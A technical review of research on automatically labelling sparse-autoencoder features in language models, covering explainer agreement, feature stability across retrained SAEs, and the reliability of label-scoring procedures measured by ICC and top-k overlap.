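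### Why three experts did better than one

To grade the experts, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. One author and Claude Opus 4.8 categorized these features separately. The author then read the model's reasons and made the final decision. The reference set therefore reflects one person's reading of the categories, with some influence from a language model.

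The researchers used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five categories. The 11 features in the "missed context" category therefore count as much as the far larger group of noisy features.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores, no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert plus classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
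| One expert, hand-assigned categories only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's categories only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

The last two rows suggest that combining the experts improved accuracy mainly by replacing the classifier's guesses with hand-assigned categories. Every feature in the reference set had a hand-assigned category from at least one expert, and each expert's hand-assigned categories were already about as good as the combined result. Replacing the guesses produced a net gain of 158 correct categories, summed over the three experts' sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of nine. The result is good evidence that experts should look at the features themselves, but only weak evidence that agreement between experts improves accuracy.

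An individual expert's overall result was barely better than that of the automatic scores, but the errors differed. The scores identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts, with their classifiers, identified between 67% and 87%. A stricter automatic rule might have caught more noisy features, because this one accepted labels with an average score above 0.35, even though random guessing should give about 0.5.

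### When the consensus misled an expert

One expert read the explainers' consensus before looking at the examples. For feature 10361, the consensus was "missing". The expert looked for that pattern, found few matches and decided that the labels needed revision. After looking more closely, the expert saw that the examples expressed the same idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the category to "well explained". The expert reversed two more decisions for similar reasons.

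One expert saw the consensus first, which led to what Kim and colleagues call anchoring. For feature 10361, the consensus was right, but the expert interpreted it too literally as a result. The other two experts, who formed their own idea from the examples first, didn't have this problem.

The explainers' consensus was wrong but still useful to another expert, who couldn't find a pattern in the examples for feature 582. The expert tried the explainers' phrase, "careful examination of records", and rejected it because several examples didn't fit.

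Explainers can also agree on reasonable labels for two features and still miss an error that only comparing the features would reveal. Feature 13143 seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state". Feature 13256 fired only on "state". The label "words beginning with 'sta'" would fit all of feature 13143's examples but wrongly predict that it fires on "state".

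### Newer explainers and human explainers

GPT-4o mini was a fairly weak explainer by the time of this study. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared its labels on Neuronpedia with labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 300 features in each of six layers. One was layer 31 of Gemma-2-9b, apparently with the same SAE that Kim and colleagues used. In that layer, about 49% of the texts written from either newer model's labels strongly activated the feature, compared with 28% for GPT-4o mini. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger explainer could therefore change which features have high consensus.

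The two newer models' labels may not be equivalent, even though their averages are nearly identical. In the trigger test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, each model passed on 86.3% of the features tested in this layer, or 259 out of 300. The 41 features each model failed on could be the same for both, or they could be entirely different, in which case the models would have different results on 82 features, more than a quarter of the sample.

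Explainers can also agree because their labels are vague. Neuronpedia's default label for feature 1943 in the same SAE was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". An explainer that He and colleagues trained named the Dart programming language instead. In their example, a text based on the default label didn't activate the feature at all, while one based on the Dart label activated it more strongly than any example in Neuronpedia's records. A second explainer could easily have agreed that the feature was about programming and still missed Dart.

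One way to test labels is to check how often different features get similar ones. He and colleagues compared 2,000 features in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar directions and measured what share of them were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar labels. If label similarity had no relation to direction, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels and 6.7% for Claude's. Two of the default labels, for features with very different directions, both began "Technical terms related to", although one feature concerned web design and the other databases.

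A consensus score is easier to interpret next to a baseline from mismatched labels. Researchers could take Llama's label for one feature and GPT-4o mini's and Gemini's labels for two other features, calculate the score, and repeat this many times. If mismatched labels often scored 0.5, a consensus of 0.67 would be much less impressive than if they usually scored zero.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three people to describe 30 features from examples and then predict which of 15 new texts would activate each one. Each person made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of these matched GPT-5-mini's, with between 10 and 15 mismatches per person.

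The scores from these predictions were less closely related, with an average correlation of 0.74. The two results are compatible because, when almost all predictions match, most features get nearly the same score from both sources, and a few mismatches can greatly affect the correlation.

The match rate shows that people and the model picked out almost the same texts, but their labels could still have differed in scope. The paper prints one set of test texts, for a feature that fires on words for round shapes. Nine of the 15 texts are unrelated to roundness, so almost any reasonable label would rule them out. One of the few difficult texts mentions the "eleventh round" of a sports series, which a label about round shapes should exclude but a label about the word "round" would include.

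Models may also agree that a feature has a clear theme without agreeing on what it is. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o rated how coherent the examples were for 75 features, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. Both models also proposed names of one to three words, but the correlation does not measure whether those names matched.

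### Labels and retrained SAEs

All these comparisons use features from an existing SAE. Retraining the SAE from a different random starting point may not reproduce all of those features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether a feature's label indicates how likely the feature is to reappear.

One study trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting values. It then looked for the features of one reference SAE in the other 95. A feature counted as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in 5% or fewer.

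Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote the labels. GPT-5 received 50 labels from each group, marked 0 or 1 without explanation. It then assigned a 0 or 1 to another 100 labels, half from each group, and got 88 right. With so few test labels, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 80% to 93%.

The two groups of labels used noticeably different words. The table shows the percentage of labels containing each word, counting only labels with detection scores above 0.7.

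| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| substring | 38.9 | 11.3 |
| starting | 27.6 | 5.2 |
| letter | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| phrase | 4.1 | 32.0 |
| expression | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| construction | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Labels for unstable features tended to describe spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. Labels for stable features more often described phrases, grammar or meaning, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. Checking labels for any single word would not match GPT-5's result. Classifying a feature as unstable whenever its label contained "substring" would be right about 64% of the time on equal numbers of stable and unstable features.

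GPT-5 would be less useful for finding unstable features in a whole SAE, where they are much rarer than stable ones. If it classified 88% of each group correctly, only about 58% of the features it marked as unstable would be unstable, even without counting features that fall between the two groups. Gerasimov and colleagues treat the experiment as supporting evidence because it used only one model and one prompt format.

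A label for an unstable feature can still be accurate. Three explainers might all correctly label a feature "words starting with Tor", even if another team's SAE for the same model has no such feature. The researchers found that the directions of unstable features, taken together, cover much the same region of the model's activity in each run. They suggest that each SAE divides this region differently. A second run might therefore contain features for other spelling patterns instead.

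Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Many labels still got high detection scores, although few features reappeared from one SAE to the next. A random network produces different activity for different tokens, which may be enough for a feature to respond to one particular word. Explainers could then agree on the right word, but their agreement would not be evidence that the model had learned anything.

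### What agreement between explainers is evidence of

Agreement between explainers at least suggests that the examples share something language models can easily describe. It is weaker evidence that the label is right if the explainers tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each explainer labels 70% of features correctly, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of ten. The table gives the chance that a label is right when every explainer gives the same one. In the last column, all the explainers make the same mistake on 20% of features, perhaps because they learned the same habits of description. Their mistakes on the other features are independent, and each explainer is still right 70% of the time overall.

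| Explainers that agree | Separate mistakes only | Same mistake on 20% of features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 73% |

Two matching labels are strong evidence that the label is correct if the explainers make separate mistakes. If they share a mistake, two matching labels are only slightly better evidence than one, and a third match makes the evidence slightly weaker. The explainers always agree when they make the shared mistake, but each extra explainer makes it less likely that they all agree on a correct label.

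Shared training is most clearly a problem when one explainer has learned from another. He and colleagues first trained their explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's default labels, which came from GPT-4o mini. Agreement between the two at that stage would mostly have shown that the imitation worked. For one feature, the explainer's label at this stage was "HTML tags and their attributes", and no text written from it strongly activated the feature. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer labels whose texts produced strong activations. Its final label for the feature specified the tags for superscript text, and all ten test texts strongly activated the feature.

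Explainers from different companies may have less in common, but they were probably trained on much of the same web text. They might all describe what words mean and miss how they are spelled, for example. Several such explainers could give the same wrong label, "stability", to the neuron in Llama that fires on "ab" in words such as "stab".

Researchers could estimate how often two explainers agree on a wrong label by testing them on units whose function is already known, such as the final-layer neurons in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. If each explainer mislabelled 30% of these units and their mistakes were independent, both would mislabel the same unit about 9% of the time. A much higher figure would mean that they tend to fail on the same units. The researchers could then check how often the wrong labels matched, since agreement is misleading only when both explainers make the same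 mistake.

Even when a unit has no known function, researchers can test a label that the models agree on by using new texts. For the Llama neuron, for example, they could use the phrase "taxi cab" to test the label "stability".

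## How much of a label's score comes from the scoring procedure

Researchers mostly rely on scores to decide which labels to trust, which features to study and which SAE design is better, because testing labels one at a time with new texts takes work. This only makes sense if a feature gets roughly the same score when someone repeats the procedure with other texts or another explainer. In 2026, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the procedure at a time and concluded that scores depend more on the procedure than on the design of the SAE. Their results support this for individual features' scores, but the evidence for average scores is much weaker, and some of the largest effects may come from how they built their tests.

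### What changed in each experiment

The study used Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. The researchers used a public SAE with 16,384 features for Pythia and trained one with 65,536 features for Apertus. From each text collection they took 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used. Gemini Flash wrote the labels, usually from the ten excerpts that activated a feature most strongly, and also scored every label in the study.

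| Choice | Versions | What changed | Features, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia, GitHub code | Examples, label and test texts | 258 / 264 |
| Draw | Five random selections of ten excerpts from the 100 strongest | Examples, label and apparently test texts | 239 / 159 |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o-mini | Label | 266 / 256 |
| Paraphrase | The original label and three rewordings | Wording of the label | 267 / 256 |

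The last column counts the features whose labels the researchers compared, though some score comparisons used fewer. Only 190 Pythia and 189 Apertus features fired on all four corpora. A feature could qualify with a single activating excerpt, and about half the Apertus features had fewer than ten, so some labels may describe only one or two examples.

Each label got a simulation, detection and fuzzing score, as well as a score for purity, a measure from Puri and colleagues. For purity, the scorer rates how well each text fits the label, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and rank the rest by the feature's activation. At each text that fits, they calculate what share of the texts up to that point fit, and then they average these shares. If six texts remain and the first, third and sixth fit, then

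purity = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

Boggust and colleagues calculated purity the same way. A label that fits every text gets a purity of 1 whatever the activations are, so purity alone can't show that a label is too broad.

Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so a single wrong answer changes the score by 0.05. For simulation, the paper describes a prediction for every token, but the printed prompt is for only one number per text. If the simulation scores are correlations between those numbers and activations, each may depend on only about 20 pairs and wouldn't be comparable with OpenAI's.

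### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the procedure changes. If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance within them is 0.03, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and an ICC of at least 0.75 is good.

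| Choice varied | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
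| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on its simulation or detection score. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the rewordings, which could have made them seem more equivalent than they were. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, so using the same model for both tasks probably isn't a serious problem for those two scores.

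Changing the explainer mattered more, and changing the corpus or the draw left little or no agreement between a feature's scores. But a low ICC doesn't always mean that scores change a lot. In the worked example, raising the variance between features from 0.01 to 0.09 would raise the ICC from 0.25 to 0.75, even though each feature's score would be just as noisy.

Detection is a real example of this. Pythia's detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.06 within a single draw. With an ICC of 0.18, this implies that a feature's score typically varied by about 0.05 between draws, or one text out of 20. The ICC is low mainly because the lasting differences between features were even smaller, at roughly 0.02.

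If all the variation within features came from the choice of test texts, using ten times as many texts would cut it from 0.03 to 0.003 in the worked example and raise the ICC to 0.77. Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many. But the ICCs from 20 texts are still relevant because researchers often use short tests. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, used only 14 texts per label in one setup.

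Fuzzing had low ICCs in every experiment, and van der Ben and colleagues call it unreliable. Its average score in the published results was between 0.51 and 0.57, and random guessing gives 0.5. Scores this close to chance reflect few real differences between features, so another run has little to reproduce. Paulo and colleagues got median fuzzing scores of about 0.75 with a different scorer and different prompts, so the result is good evidence against this version of fuzzing but not against fuzzing in general.

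### The same pattern of draws in two models

According to van der Ben and colleagues, average scores stay stable and hide the changes in single features. This is true of detection, whose average on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. It isn't true of simulation or purity:

| Draw | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Purity, Pythia | Purity, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
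| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

If every feature had its own random selection of excerpts, lucky and unlucky selections would mostly cancel out. With about 200 features, chance would typically move the average simulation score by only 0.02 or so. Pythia's averages differ by as much as 0.65, and Apertus, a different model with different features, has almost the same pattern.

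Something must therefore have affected all the features in a draw at once. A shared random seed could do this, for example by picking excerpts from the same ranks for every feature or shuffling every test into the same order. The negative averages in the fifth draw are also suspicious, because they mean the scorer's predictions tended to run opposite to the true activations, even though detection scores for the same draw were normal. The paper attributes the instability to which examples were sampled but doesn't explain why the same draws did badly in both models.

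The shifts lower the ICC because it counts any change in a feature's score as variation within the feature, even one that all features share. On Pythia, the shifts would have limited the ICC for simulation to about 0.5 even if all five draws had ranked the features identically. But the ranking also changed between draws. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that subtracting each draw's average would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

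A mistake in assembling the tests could also have scrambled the rankings, so the simulation and purity results for draws need to be repeated with a separate seed for each feature. The detection results don't have this problem.

### How much the top ten changes

Someone who wants a few good features to study will care less about the ICC than about whether the same features rank highest when scored again. The Jaccard overlap measures this by dividing the number of features that appear in both top-ranked lists by the number that appear in at least one. Two top-ten lists that share five features contain 15 different features, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33.

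Some overlap would occur by chance. For lists of k features from a pool of N, the expected overlap is about

k / (2N − k)

For random lists of ten from a pool of 250, the expected overlap is 10/490, or 0.02. The *lift* is the actual overlap divided by this figure, so two lists that share five features have a lift of about 16. A lift of 1 matches random lists, which share an average of 0.4 features in this pool. The table gives the average lift for top-ten lists, with Pythia before Apertus.

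| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 / 0.97 | 4.34 / 9.22 | 2.81 / 1.65 | 3.85 / 4.57 |
| Draw | 0.82 / 0.97 | 2.09 / 0.99 | 6.19 / 4.52 | 1.68 / 2.22 |
| Explainer | 12.15 / 6.07 | 2.56 / 6.07 | 8.58 / 8.60 | 20.83 / 3.82 |
| Paraphrase | 28.22 / 43.76 | 42.87 / 43.76 | 9.25 / 12.07 | 42.87 / 30.20 |

When the draw or corpus changed, the new top ten by simulation score resembled the original no more than two random lists resemble each other. About nine of the top ten by detection score stayed there after a rewording.

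The paper's text doesn't always match its tables. It gives one Apertus figure as 43.87 where the table has 43.76, which makes no difference. More importantly, the text reports a simulation lift of 0.68 between the Pile and C4 on both models, but in the table 0.68 is the figure for the whole corpus experiment on Pythia, and Apertus has 0.97.

The paper also makes an error in comparing rewordings by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The lifts it lists for Gemini are from Apertus, while the ICCs beside them, and apparently all the GPT-4o-mini results, are from Pythia. The paper concludes that Gemini's rewordings gave more stable rankings on all four scores, but with Pythia's lifts, GPT-4o-mini's gave the more stable ranking for fuzzing (17.5 against 9.25 for Gemini's).

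The explainer experiment has only two lists per score, so the number of features they shared can be calculated from the lift. For detection on Pythia, the lift of 2.56 corresponds to one shared feature in the top ten and six in the top 20, although the ICC was 0.75. Ties are a likely reason for the small overlap. Detection scores come in steps of 0.05, and every score in the paper's printed examples is 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If many features tie near the top, the order in which the software lists them can determine which ones make the top ten. A longer test would produce fewer ties.

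### Dividing up the variance

To compare the sources of variation, van der Ben and colleagues treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term after the average is a random effect with its own variance, and a source's share is its variance divided by the total variance. The results also include a share for paraphrasing, which the printed formula omits. *Architecture* is the SAE's design, and the study compared standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The table gives the shares in percent.

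| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
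| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Here too, the text gives some different numbers, such as 59% instead of 50% for the effect of draws on Pythia's simulation scores.

The paper's main claim is that the four procedural sources together outweigh architecture. Comparing the sum of four sources with a single source favors this claim, but the corpus alone has a larger share than architecture in every row. The claim therefore holds without the sum or the doubtful draw results. Architecture outweighs the explainer and the wording in one row, detection on Apertus.

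A bigger problem is that the five shares in each row already add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features. They seem to be shares of the variance these five sources produce, not of the total variance, as the paper describes them. They can't show how much of a score reflects the feature itself.

The comparison with architecture may not be like for like either. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to one another, so a change of architecture can only appear in the average score. A change of corpus can also raise some features' scores and lower others'. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three architectures and from 0.57 to 0.71 across the four corpora. These ranges are almost equally wide, yet the figures in the table are 2% for architecture and 38% for the corpus. The gap probably comes from changes in individual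 features' scores, which would largely cancel out in a comparison of two SAEs' averages.

On Apertus, the average detection score was 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for each of the other two architectures. The paper describes all the differences between architectures on Apertus as small, but this one is about 0.7 standard deviations. It may have little to do with architecture, because the same BatchTopK SAE, with the same corpus and explainer, averaged about 0.70 on detection in three experiments but 0.62 in the explainer experiment. Its average simulation score was higher in the explainer experiment, at 0.67 instead of about 0.5.

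The described procedure doesn't explain this, but the experiments used different sets of features, and leaving out features with very few activating excerpts could have changed the averages. If so, the rule for including features is another procedural choice that affects scores, and its effect was as large as the apparent difference between the architectures.

### Average scores in other studies

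Average scores can be much more repeatable than scores for single features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. One test labels a random sample of features and scores the labels by a form of detection. Chanin ran it five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with a new random seed each time. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of 0.016 or more between two SAEs is unlikely to come from the seed.

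Even a precisely measured average may not identify the better of two similar SAEs, because variation from retraining can hide the difference in quality. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, three times each, and tested them at several points during training. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and the label-based score wasn't one of them.

The difference between averages and single features also helps explain an apparent conflict with Paulo and colleagues, who found that it "doesn't matter much" whether they used the dataset that the SAE was trained on. They were comparing ways to label existing SAEs, so they almost certainly changed the source of the example texts, which is close to what the corpus experiment changed. Van der Ben and colleagues instead interpret the finding as being about the data used to train SAEs, which would leave room for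 a large effect of the corpus used for labelling and scoring.

The two findings are compatible because changing the corpus can reorder the features by score while barely changing the average. Paulo and colleagues compared typical scores over more than 500 features, and average detection scores on Pythia also changed little between corpora, from 0.66 on the Pile to 0.69 on code.

Some of that reordering may be legitimate. A feature for legal language should be easier to label on a corpus with many contracts than on one of computer code. van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't explain disagreement between the Pile and C4, because both are general text. Their argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The ICCs cover all four corpora together, and the only lift the paper reports for this pair seems to be the one for the whole experiment. A separate ICC for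 the Pile and C4 would show whether the disagreement persists between similar corpora.

### Similar labels with different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues found that when two runs give a feature similar labels, the scores often differ. One Pythia feature had nearly the same label in all five draws. In three of them the label, as printed, was "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the label was the same, the difference in simulation scores must come from the test texts or the scorer.

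The paper also makes a more general claim, that labels stayed similar in all four experiments. On Apertus, the average cosine similarity between a feature's labels was 0.82 across corpora, 0.84 across explainers, 0.88 across draws and 0.95 across rewordings. These numbers seem high, but like consensus scores, they need a baseline from mismatched labels. One Apertus feature had these labels:

- titles, headings or introductory sentences (the Pile)
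- the end of a phrase (C4)
- passive constructions with "by" (Wikipedia)
- assembly-language source code (GitHub)

The average similarity of these four labels was 0.81, almost the same as the average across corpora. This suggests that labels from different corpora often had very little in common. One feature isn't enough for a baseline, but the finding that similar labels can get different scores would hold for draws and for the algebra feature whatever a full baseline showed.

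Different labels can also get similar scores. Another Apertus feature had labels about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub. The labels' simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82, and their detection scores were 0.60 or 0.65. These labels lead to very different predictions, though the researchers interpret the similar scores as stability. Each label had to fit only the corpus it came from, as did "cooking questions" and "saying goodbye". Scoring each label on the other three corpora would show whether any of them describes the feature in general.

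### A stability check for scores

van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers check their scoring procedure before they interpret differences between SAEs. The check repeats the procedure several times while varying one choice, by default the draw, because new draws are cheap and often caused the most instability. The researchers then calculate two numbers:

| Measure | Needed to pass | Meaning of a failure |
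|---|---|---|
| Average ICC | at least 0.5 | Scores are unreliable when this choice changes |
| Lift for the top k features | at least 2 | The choice of top features is close to chance |

The five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 calls to a language model, so a check of a few hundred features is affordable.

They also propose that papers report:

- the corpus, with its size and domain
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
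- the number of draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability, either the ICC or the lift

The list leaves out several things that could matter just as much, such as the scorer, the scoring prompt, the number of test texts and the rule for including features. The study used one scorer and examined one layer in each model, so we can't tell from it how much either choice affects the results. Jin and colleagues repeated their scoring with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the type of SAE. Scores from two models by the same company were therefore similar but not interchangeable, and scores from different companies' models may differ more.

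The threshold for lift is low. In a pool of 250 features, two top-ten lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average. Detection on Pythia passed both thresholds when the explainer changed, with an ICC of 0.75 and a lift of 2.56, but the two lists shared only one feature. Someone who plans to study the ten best features should also check how many features the lists share, and decide in advance how many would be enough.

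Failing the check is more informative than passing it, though it doesn't always mean the labels are bad. The ICC could be low because the test is too short or because all the features are about equally easy to label. The standard deviation of each feature's score across runs would help distinguish these cases, because it directly measures how much the score changes.

A procedure that passes could still measure the wrong thing. For example, a score that only counted how often a feature fires on a fixed set of texts would be identical in every draw, so it would pass without testing the label. Scores can also be stable because every test set lacks near misses, as with the label "year 2000 and 2001". Chanin tested some other SAE measures on artificial data with known answers, but couldn't do this for the label-based score because it needs real text.

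Even SAEs trained on models with random weights can get high label scores, as Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports similar results for Pythia models of many sizes, with scores often close to those for trained models. It would therefore be useful to also run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and see whether its scores are clearly lower.
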